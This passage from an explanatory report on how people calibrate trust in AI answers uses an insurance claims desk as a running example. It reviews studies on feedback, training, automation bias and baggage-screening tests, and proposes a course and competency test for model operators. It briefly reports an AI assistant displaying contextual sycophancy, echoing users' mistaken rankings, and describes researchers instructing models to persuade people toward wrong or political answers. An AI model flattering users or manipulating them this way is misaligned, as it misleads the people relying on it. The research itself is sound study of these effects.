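For example, suppose the desk takes the 120 answers in the claims log that were marked 95% and corrects their label to 80%, and the claims handler believes it. Her trust is now well calibrated. But if she has to accept or reject each answer without reading the policy, her best choice is still to accept all 120, so she makes the same 96 right decisions as before.

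Acting on her lower trust could even make her decisions worse. If she rejected a fifth of the answers at random, she would reject 24, of which about 19 would be right. She could then expect to make about 82 right decisions instead of 96.

The corrected figure is useful if it changes which answers she checks. Suppose a wrong promise costs the company £200, a check costs £15 of her time, and checking always finds the error. If the model is right 95% of the time, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is £10, so she shouldn't check. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected loss is £40, so she should. Checking all 120 answers would then cost £1,800 and prevent £4,800 of losses. She would still have to check 96 correct answers, because the label doesn't show which 24 are wrong.

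Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern on exam questions, which people also answered themselves after seeing the model's answers. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at recognising which of its answers were likely to be right, but their own answers were no more accurate. They had little knowledge with which to replace a doubtful answer. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

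Being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee better results either. The participants in the medical study could search the web, but none of the three displays improved their accuracy significantly. The questions were hard to research, and one participant who reported checking carefully and being highly confident got only half of them right. The claims handler is in a better position, because she can usually settle a question by reading the policy.

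People also mix up how likely an answer is to be right with how much an error would matter. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by language models. One respondent trusted the information 100% if an error was acceptable, but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. The model is no more accurate when an error is acceptable. The stakes should change how sure a person needs to be before acting, which may be what this respondent was adjusting.

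### Experts and novices

The studies disagree about whether knowing the subject helps. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how well they would do on each exam topic without the model. When judging GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half the questions right had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, with no evidence of a real difference. The two groups' ECEs were almost identical, at 0.289 and 0.292. But participants rated themselves, and few can have been real experts.

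Palod and colleagues asked people whether they knew the solution to each problem. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80.0% of the time. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Seeing arguments for and against the answer seemed to help people who said they couldn't solve the problem, who were then right 56.7% of the time. People who said they knew the solution were right only 61.5% of the time with the arguments, though that figure probably rests on very few judgements.

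Both results make sense if the benefit comes from knowing the answer to the particular question. If the claims handler remembers that this policy stops covering a house after it has stood empty for 30 days, she will reject the model's answer about the burst pipe whatever confidence it states. If she doesn't remember, her years in insurance may not help her judge whether this answer, given with 95% confidence, is correct.

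The trivia tournament had no novices, but its results support the same conclusion. The teams' skill at trivia did not predict their skill at using AI. One strong team too often ignored correct AI answers, one weak team too often accepted wrong ones, and teams in the middle balanced the two errors best. Nine teams are too few to settle the question, and none of these studies gave working professionals and beginners the same task with the same model. However, the teams got better over the rounds at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, which suggests that they learned something from using the AIs that they had not learned from years of trivia.

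## What training changes in how operators rely on a model

Training can reduce the number of wrong answers an operator accepts just by making her more suspicious of every answer. Suppose that before training, the claims handler accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. She then makes about 139 correct decisions on the 200 answers in the log. If a course lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, she makes about 122. If a course lowers only her acceptance of wrong answers, by the same amount, she makes about 150. Both courses reduce the number of wrong answers she accepts equally, so counting only those errors would not show which course was better.

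Researchers have tried showing people how each answer turned out, exposing them to AI failures, giving them general warnings or lessons, and teaching them where a particular AI goes wrong. Not all of the studies measured both rates.

### Showing people how each answer turned out

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn from experience to correct an AI's confidence figures. Each of their 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and immediately saw whether that judgement was right. The experiment had 50 trials and took about nine minutes, and participants earned a one-cent bonus for each right judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance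 only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

The AI was right half the time, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions. The table shows the median confidence of the AI's answers, calculated from the published settings, and the share of participants' judgements that were right.

| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
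|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants using the overconfident AI became better at judging when to rely on it. The share of its wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, and by the end they accepted 92% of its right ones.

The reversed version was much harder. At first, participants accepted 68% of its wrong answers and only 51% of its right ones. By the end, these averages were 35% and 73%, but 44% of participants still got no more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other versions. Operators could meet reversed confidence in practice, since several models stated higher confidence on wrong answers when they judged authors' ages.

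### How people recalibrate a confidence figure

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities for each person, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to confidence (w). If the AI states confidence c, the person's own estimate v that the answer is right follows from

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the stated confidence, which is zero at 50%, so baseline trust sets how far the person trusts an answer given with 50% confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every stated confidence at face value. At w = 0 the person ignores stated confidence, and when w is negative, the person trusts an answer less as its stated confidence rises.

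After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is the prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

Change in b = α × (g − v)

Change in w = β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α and β, vary between people and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. Psychologists call this kind of update a Rescorla–Wagner rule.

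Participants started with an average trust (b) of 0.60 and an average sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence (w) of 0.69, so an answer given with 60% confidence seemed about 71% likely to be right. For errors by the overconfident AI, the average learning rates were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. At those rates, if the 60% answer is wrong, trust falls to 0.27, sensitivity falls only to 0.68, and the next answer given with 60% confidence seems 63% likely to be right. If the AI then gives a right answer with 90% confidence, sensitivity rises to 0.85. By trial 50, trust averaged −1.9 and sensitivity about 2.8. A person with those values would give an answer marked 60% about a 32% chance of being right and one marked 90% about a 99% chance.

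This model correctly predicted 75% of participants' judgements. It may also explain why some people failed with the reversed AI. Those who learned ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, while those who didn't ended near zero. After an AI error, the non-learners' learning rate for sensitivity was 0.015, against 0.50 for the learners. The non-learners had stopped using the AI's confidence figures but hadn't noticed that they were informative when read backwards. For the claims handler, who can open the policy, ignoring a misleading figure would be a fairly safe mistake.

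### Why the dots were easier than a claims desk

The AI's confidence in this experiment was far more informative than a language model's usually is. A participant who knew the settings could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The settings also imply an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.65 for the claims log. Even the "overconfident" AI was right more than 99% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. It was overconfident on answers it marked around 50% or 60%, which were nearly always wrong. Participants therefore only had to learn a higher cut-off of about 75%.

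No cut-off would do this for the claims handler, because at least half the answers are right at every confidence level in her log. Even if she learned perfectly, it would only help her choose which answers to check.

Participants also saw an error on about every other trial, immediately and without having to look for it. The claims handler would meet errors less often and would recognise one only if she read the policy or a customer complained. If she checked only answers with low stated confidence, she would never learn how often the others were wrong. Li and Steyvers mention the single session and the immediate feedback as limitations, and note that participants had no chance to form an independent judgement.

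An experiment with more natural tasks found less evidence of learning. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then reported how accurate they expected it to be. Their estimate didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

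People who didn't change their reports may still have learned something. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and gives this expectation as much weight as ten past answers. After one more right answer, the estimate should rise to (8 + 1) / 11, or 82%, a change that many people would round away. After a wrong answer, it should drop to 8/11, or 73%. Reports did change more often when the outcome was further from what people expected. When they changed, the size of the change roughly matched this kind of calculation, although Biswas and colleagues warn against treating those cases as representative. The claims handler would therefore learn little from a long run of right answers, however attentive she was.

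### What happens when nobody reveals the answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran the same experiment with and without feedback. Students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how often students switched to the model's answer.

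| The model's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback (123 students) | Switched, no feedback (128 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The researchers had run these two experiments at different times, so they repeated the comparison with 420 randomly assigned students. Some received one-line hints instead of conversations. This time the model always argued against a right answer in the last round, and students had been 95% sure of that answer on average. Among those who had conversations and feedback, 67% gave up the right answer if the model had a good record, and 21% if it had a bad one. Without feedback, the shares were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

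Feedback taught these students how far to trust the model in general, but not how to recognise a bad argument. A good record made them more willing to accept a wrong answer from it. In the first experiment, their accuracy on the final question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. The claims handler could make the same mistake if 20 right answers about household policies led her to trust the model on an old commercial policy.

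The format of the advice also mattered. Across all conditions of the third experiment, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, but only 17% did after a one-line hint. An operator who practises only on short verdicts may be poorly prepared for a model that argues its case in conversation. However, GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade, and a model in ordinary use may try less hard to do so.

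Students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong version of the model as wrong more often than the always-right version (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have suggested more learning than their decisions did.

### Exposing trainees to failures

The research on failures comes mostly from simulators that predate language models. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms for faults and suggested diagnoses. Operators could make an omission error, missing a fault because the aid raised no alarm, or a commission error, following a wrong diagnosis.

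The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned apparently learned about as much from one failure in the test as the others had from practice.

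At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms hadn't made the students better at catching wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely when there was no alarm. If operators of language models learn in the same way, practice with wrong answers about coverage won't help the claims handler notice that the model has left out a deadline.

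The 2008 experiment analysed only 23 people. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a newer version of the simulator to study the effect of wrong diagnoses. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave everyone one at the end. The final wrong diagnosis misled nine of the students who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%) and two of those who had (4.5%). Because so few people were misled, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

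Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the last failure, those who had seen an early failure looked up 97.4% of the information needed for a full check, compared with 92.0% for the rest. They didn't take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and partly recovered over about the next hour, but their checking stayed at the higher level throughout the session. This is closer to appropriate reliance than to general distrust, because they kept using the aid and checked it more thoroughly.

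More checking didn't always reveal the error. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked up everything they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed to have looked at the figures without taking them in. A claims handler can likewise open the right policy and miss the exclusion.

Far fewer people followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2010 study than in the 2008 study, possibly because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test in diagnosing faults without the aid. This is only a guess, since the studies differed in other ways too, but it is a reason to make sure operators can do the work themselves before teaching them to supervise a model.

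A review from the same year, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two experiments are consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated. But training would still be useful if it cut the share of staff who follow bad advice from 20% to 5%.

### Warnings and general lessons about AI

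All the students in the simulator experiments had heard a warning, and many still made the errors it described. Warnings can work better in other settings. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that tried to change their political views. Some saw a short warning that people can instruct such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Their views changed 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

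The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI in general, which suggests that they applied it to the specific conversation. The warning also described how the model might mislead them, which is more useful than hearing that a system can fail. But everyone in this study faced a model that had been instructed to sway them, so being less influenced counted as success. At the claims desk, where most of the model's answers are right, a warning that halved the influence of every answer would do more harm than good.

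Lessons about AI tend to make people more cautious, but it is less clear that they make them more discerning. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a short workshop for middle-school pupils who then used a language model on science problems. Compared with other pupils, they accepted vague prompts less often and asked more follow-up questions. When judging the model's replies, they also took more account of whether the prompt had been specific enough. But overall they were only slightly better at telling good prompts from vague ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

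People's own reports of what they have learned are weaker evidence still, because they don't measure whether anyone would catch a wrong answer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model going through training, and 133 received a different lesson. The role-play group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, against 51.4 in the other group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

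The most realistic trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow a model's mistakes when they were free to ignore it. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, and those who saw flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

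So 20 hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have scored even lower, or about the same.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. The control group saw only the advice, while the treatment group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a colour-coded rating averaged from three other language models. The treatment group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The treatment was an on-screen display rather than more training, but the result shows that the doctors'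 earlier training had left room for improvement.

Training can also improve the model's advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for a survival scenario, first on their own and then with an AI assistant. People who started with a poor ranking got worse advice because the assistant tended to repeat their ideas. After a lesson on prompting, the assistant copied fewer of their mistakes and its advice improved, although errors still spread. Everyone received some version of the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain. The claims handler should still form her own view before she asks the model, but it would be wise to leave that view out of her prompt.

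### Teaching where a particular model fails

Teaching operators where a model is weak could help them find more errors without checking more answers. In the earlier claims log example, 24 of the 120 answers marked 95% were wrong, and 20 of those errors were among the 40 answers about old commercial policies. If the claims handler checked 40 of the 120 answers at random, she could expect to find eight errors, but she would find 20 if she knew the model was weak on those policies and checked those 40 answers instead.

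*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested lessons of this kind. Its method looks for groups of cases in which people should rely more on the AI or more on themselves, and describes each group in words. In one test, which involved spotting traffic lights in road images, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own, but people who used the AI without any training were right only 77.2% of the time. If the two made independent errors, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right about 96% of the time. Onboarding with the lessons raised accuracy, but a comparison version of the onboarding did not raise it significantly.

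On exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, the same method did not improve people's accuracy. The AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. People who used it reached around 75%, slightly better than the AI by itself, whether or not they had received the lessons. When a model is that much more accurate than people, following it is already a good rule, and a lesson about its weak spots adds little. The claims desk is different because someone who reads the policy can usually correct the model.

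*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) has trainees discover an AI's weak spots. They make a decision on a real case, see similar cases and the features they share, and then explain how well the AI does on them. The study used a simulated AI with known weak spots, so it could check whether trainees had drawn the right lesson. It also warns that someone could fake the AI's predictions in the examples and teach workers to rely on it where they shouldn't. An employer who buys a ready-made course from the model's supplier should therefore test the lessons against its own cases.

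Simply telling people that a model has limits seems to achieve much less. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions after one of five introductions. The fullest introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Compared with an introduction without examples, it had small and inconsistent effects on how well people's trust in each assessment matched the AI's performance. Showing good examples or bad ones made no difference. Participants never learned which assessments were right, and their trust became no better calibrated over the 15 cases.

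The most likely reason is that participants had nothing to act on. Knowing that a blurred photograph can mislead the AI doesn't help someone looking at a sharp one, whereas a claims handler can act on "check the old commercial policies". Even when a lesson is specific, people may not understand why it holds. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) used tutorials drawn from a model to teach people to tell deceptive texts from genuine ones. Participants found the training useful but couldn't understand why the model treated certain words as signs of deception. They could repeat such a rule but would struggle to judge when it no longer applied.

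### How long the effects last and whether they reach real work

None of these studies tested trained staff on their ordinary work weeks or months later. Practice with failures has the best evidence of a lasting effect, but that evidence shows only that students kept checking more carefully for about two hours on the same simulator. Feedback on outcomes changed decisions within a single short session. The trial with doctors came closest to real work because it gave professionals a professional task, but it could not isolate the effect of their training. These studies provide no evidence that the benefit of general warnings or lessons on a model's weak spots lasts after people return to a busy job.

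Some learning could even do harm after a model update. If the average participant switched to the underconfident AI after 50 trials with the overconfident one, they would start with a baseline trust of −1.9. The new AI typically states 50% when it is right, but the participant would give such an answer only a 13% chance of being correct and reject it. Li and Steyvers didn't test this switch, and people would presumably adjust in time, as they did to the first AI. But participants in the experiment never waited more than seconds for the next outcome. An operator at the claims desk could reject good answers for weeks if the supplier fixed the model's overconfidence without telling her.

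Lessons about a model's weak spots also go out of date when the model changes. If a new version handles commercial policies well but struggles with some type of household claim, a handler who was taught to check the commercial policies will spend her time on the wrong files.

Large employers could find out how long the effects of training last without much extra work. They could train half of a team and, a month later, ask everyone to accept or reject the same set of the model's answers, which someone has already checked. Comparing how many right and wrong answers each half accepts would show what the training had changed. The employer could then train the other half.

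## Building a training course and a competency test for one model

The claims desk already has 200 of the model's answers and a record of which were right, and it can use them to build a course and a test. To turn these into a qualification, it can measure the model, set rules for its use, test the operators, and repeat the work when the model changes. Experiments or long practice in other jobs support some of these steps, and the rest are proposals.

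### Measuring the model on the desk's own cases

The desk should pick the 200 closed claims for its log at random. If colleagues mostly checked answers that looked odd, the log would contain too many errors and make the model seem worse than it is. The desk should run the claims through the current version of the model, with the usual prompt and the documents an operator would normally attach. It should also decide in advance how to sort the claims, for example into household policies and old commercial ones.

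To make the answer key, two experienced handlers can read each policy independently, and a third can settle their disagreements. The company's original decisions aren't a safe key because some old refusals were probably wrong. Making a new key is slow, but the desk can reuse it for every later version of the model.

NIST's *Measure*, the part of its playbook on measurement, says that current AI systems are brittle and transfer poorly to new settings, so organisations will need local evaluations and continuous monitoring. The claims desk therefore can't rely on the supplier's figures. *Measure* also recommends using assessors who weren't front-line developers of the system. At the desk, the equivalent would be someone other than the manager who chose the model.

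### Turning stated confidence into measured confidence

The next step is to make a table showing how often the model has been right at each stated confidence. The split in the 95% group comes from the earlier example. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Stated confidence | Kind of policy | Right | Measured confidence | 95% interval |
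|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | All | 96 of 120 | 80% | 72–86% |
| 95% | Household | 76 of 80 | 95% | 88–98% |
| 95% | Old commercial | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35–65% |
| 75% | All | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 55% | All | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33–67% |

The table only applies to new claims that resemble the logged ones, with the same model and prompt.

### A rule for when to check

Suppose a searchable archive has cut the time needed to read a policy from fifteen minutes to ten. A missed error costs 60 minutes to put right, and a check catches every error. If p is the chance that an answer is right, sending it unchecked costs an average of 60 × (1 − p) minutes, and checking it costs 10. The claims handler should therefore check when

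60 × (1 − p) > 10, which means p < 1 − 10/60, or about 83%

If she took the model's stated 95% confidence at face value, she would expect to lose an average of 3 minutes by not checking, so she wouldn't check. But the model's measured accuracy is 80%, which raises the average loss to 12 minutes, so she should check.

However, the interval for the measured 80% runs from 72% to 86%, which includes the 83% threshold, so the desk can't yet be sure that checking is worthwhile. If the share of right answers stayed at 80%, the desk would need roughly 550 answers, 430 more than it has, for the whole interval to fall below 83%.

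Meanwhile, the desk should check. If the true rate is 86%, each check wastes an average of 1.6 minutes, but if it is 72%, each skipped check loses an average of 6.8 minutes. Checking also adds cases to the log, so the desk collects the missing ones while following its best estimate.

Sorting the answers by kind of policy settles the question much sooner. The interval for household policies is entirely above 83%, and the one for old commercial policies is entirely below it. This table shows what different rules would have cost on the 200 answers.

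| Rule | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 59 | 59 hours |
| Take stated confidence at face value | 80 | 24 | 37 hours 20 minutes |
| Use measured confidence (check everything) | 200 | 0 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Same, but skip household answers marked 95% | 120 | 4 | 24 hours |

Like the corrected percentages earlier, the last rule looks a little better here than it would on new claims. If the desk had tried many ways of dividing the answers until one looked striking, the result could be a fluke. That is unlikely with a gap as large as 95% versus 50%, but it would be sensible to test the rule on forty new household answers before anyone stops checking.

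Real checks also miss some errors. If a check finds only 80% of errors, it saves an average of 48 × (1 − p) minutes, and the threshold falls to 79%. The answers marked 95% would then be just reliable enough to send unchecked. To set the rule properly, the desk needs to know what share of errors its operators find, which the operator test can measure.

### Writing down the limits

Operators need the result as a short list of instructions. For the claims desk, it might look like this.

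| Work | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Household policy, stated 95%, a mistake would cost under 80 minutes | Send; check a random one in twenty |
| Any other household answer | Check |
| Old commercial policy | Check, whatever the stated confidence |
| Any claim where a mistake would cost 1,000 minutes or more | A second person reads the policy as well |
| Policy not attached, or a kind of policy missing from the log | Do not use the model |

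The 80-minute limit comes from the lower end of the household interval. If the model could be wrong 12% of the time, a ten-minute check saves more time than it takes, on average, once a mistake would waste more than about 82 minutes. The random checks show whether the other answers in that group are getting worse.

The limit is 1,000 minutes because, from that point on, the log doesn't hold enough evidence to justify skipping a check. When a mistake would lose that much time, the threshold is 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the model is wrong less than 1% of the time, the desk would need about 300 right answers in a row on that kind of claim. Few offices will have that many, so a second person has to read the policy even if the model's stated confidence is 99%.

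NIST similarly suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance, say what to do when it exceeds them, and document any risks they can't measure. Aviation and nuclear power have long used written limits. But this list is a proposal, and the figures would differ in another office.

### What the course should contain

The course can be short, perhaps half a day, because it covers one model and a few kinds of claim. Operators would learn the list of limits and the reasons for each figure. They would then practise on real answers from the model, writing down their own view before seeing each answer and finding out immediately whether they had judged it correctly.

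The practice set should include confident wrong answers about old commercial policies, where the model is weakest. It should also include answers that are accurate but leave out a deadline or an exclusion, because practice with one kind of failure didn't protect the students in the simulator experiments from another.

The half-day length and the mix are both guesses. The training experiments support giving feedback and showing people failures, but none of them tested this combination on office staff.

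### Testing operators with planted answers

For the test, each operator accepts, checks or rejects answers that the desk has already graded, working at her normal pace. The desk then counts her misses, which are wrong answers she accepts after any checking, and her needless rejections, which are right answers she rejects after any checking. Each kind of mistake needs its own pass mark.

Under the checking rule, she should send household answers marked 95% without reading the policy, so she has done her job if she sends a wrong one that the desk planted. When scoring, the desk should count that error against the rule. It should count a miss against her only if she skipped a required check, or read the policy and overlooked the problem. This also partly protects her from blame for errors that the company chose to tolerate.

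A short test would pass too many weak operators. Suppose the desk wants people who catch at least 80% of the errors in answers they are supposed to check. With 20 wrong answers and a pass mark of 16, someone who really catches only 70% has a 24% chance of passing. With 40 wrong answers and a pass mark of 32, that chance drops to 11%, and someone who catches 90% passes 98% of the time. But the log has only 59 wrong answers, so a test with 40 would leave 19 for practice.

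### What airport X-ray screening shows

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. The screener then gets a message saying whether she spotted it. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to 1964, when Broadbent discussed similar suggestions for people who watched radar screens or inspected factory goods.

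The results have consequences. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they resume work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

The best evidence that planted targets help people find real ones comes from the laboratory. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter among similar letters, and the target appeared in only 10% of the real displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained the target, with feedback after each, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a harder version with two possible targets, the share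 of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

When the researchers planted only one of the two target letters, students got no better at finding the other. The claims desk should therefore plant every kind of error that matters, including omissions. Becker and colleagues also conclude that planting works more by leading people to expect more targets than by giving them feedback. If so, the effect may fade when the planting stops.

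A letter search is much simpler than reading an insurance policy. Airport hit rates don't show that the laboratory effect carries over to more complex work, because finding planted guns doesn't prove that screeners find more real ones. The effect also concerns rare targets, whereas 20% of the answers marked 95% in the log are wrong. Planting would probably improve the desk's vigilance more with a model that was right 98% of the time.

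TIP also shows how hard it is to score one person reliably. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. If the score measures a stable skill, the two rates should correlate strongly.

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Planted images | One per 50 bags | One per 30 bags |
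| Difficulty | Standard images, most of them found | Harder images, half of them harmless bags |
| Correlation over one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation over the longest period | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

The cabin scores were nearly useless for telling screeners apart, probably because almost everyone found almost everything. The hold system also kept each bomb in the same bag, so the difficulty varied less than in the cabin images. A claims test made up of obvious errors would have the same weakness as the cabin images because everyone would pass.

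The researchers could count false alarms properly in the hold system because it included harmless bags. For cabin bags with no planted image, the alarm rate ranged from 0% to 19%, but some of those alarms could have been for real threats. A high hit rate may therefore just mean that a screener stops a lot of bags. The claims desk avoids this problem by planting right answers as well as wrong ones.

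Planted test cases are also hard to make realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed a scenario no attacker would choose. The share was 8% for images in bags and 65% for images over loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The claims desk should use the model's own past errors and update the names and dates, since operators would recognise a claim from three years ago as a test.

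The desk could plant answers in the ordinary queue, as airports do, if the software stops them before they reach a customer. With thirty claims a day and one planted answer in every thirty, it would take 80 working days to get through 40 wrong and 40 right answers. That is too slow for a first qualification, but the method would be useful for monitoring people afterwards.

Someone from outside the team should run the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items past American screeners. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. GAO also reports that new X-ray machines ran for an extended period with threat image projection (TIP) switched off because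 the software was incompatible, and that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in 2013. A claims desk could lose its test in the same way when it moves to a new product.

### Measuring again after an update

A more accurate model can make its users do worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes experiments in which people worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Team performance improved if the new version kept the old one's pattern of errors, but fell if it made mistakes where the old one had been right, because people had learned to trust it there. Performance later settled again.

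The same could happen at the claims desk. Suppose an update raises accuracy on the 120 answers marked 95% confident from 80% to 85%, but the model now gets 38 of the 40 commercial answers right and only 64 of the 80 household ones.

| Version and rule | Checks | Errors missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, check commercial answers | 40 | 4 | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| New version, same rule | 40 | 16 | 22 hours 40 minutes |
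| New version, check household answers instead | 80 | 2 | 15 hours 20 minutes |

An operator who followed her training would more than double the cost of using the model, although the model had improved. Even with the right rule, the new version would cost the desk more than the old one, because its errors fall in the larger group.

The desk can catch this by running the 200 old cases through the new version before anyone uses it. The answer key already exists, so someone only has to compare the new answers with it. The most useful figure is the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Adding a small set of recent claims would guard against the old cases becoming unrepresentative.

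If the list of limits stays the same, a short notice to operators is probably enough. If an instruction changes, they should practise on the new errors and take the test again. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* also proposes a way to retrain a model so that it makes fewer new errors, with some loss of accuracy, but only the supplier can do that.

### Keeping the operator's own skill

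The list of limits assumes that the claims handler can still read a policy well. If the model answers most questions for her, she may lose some of that skill. The best-known evidence of this kind of loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The doctors used it only on some days. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

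The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and there was no control group. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but something else could have changed during those months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed nearly the same.

In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

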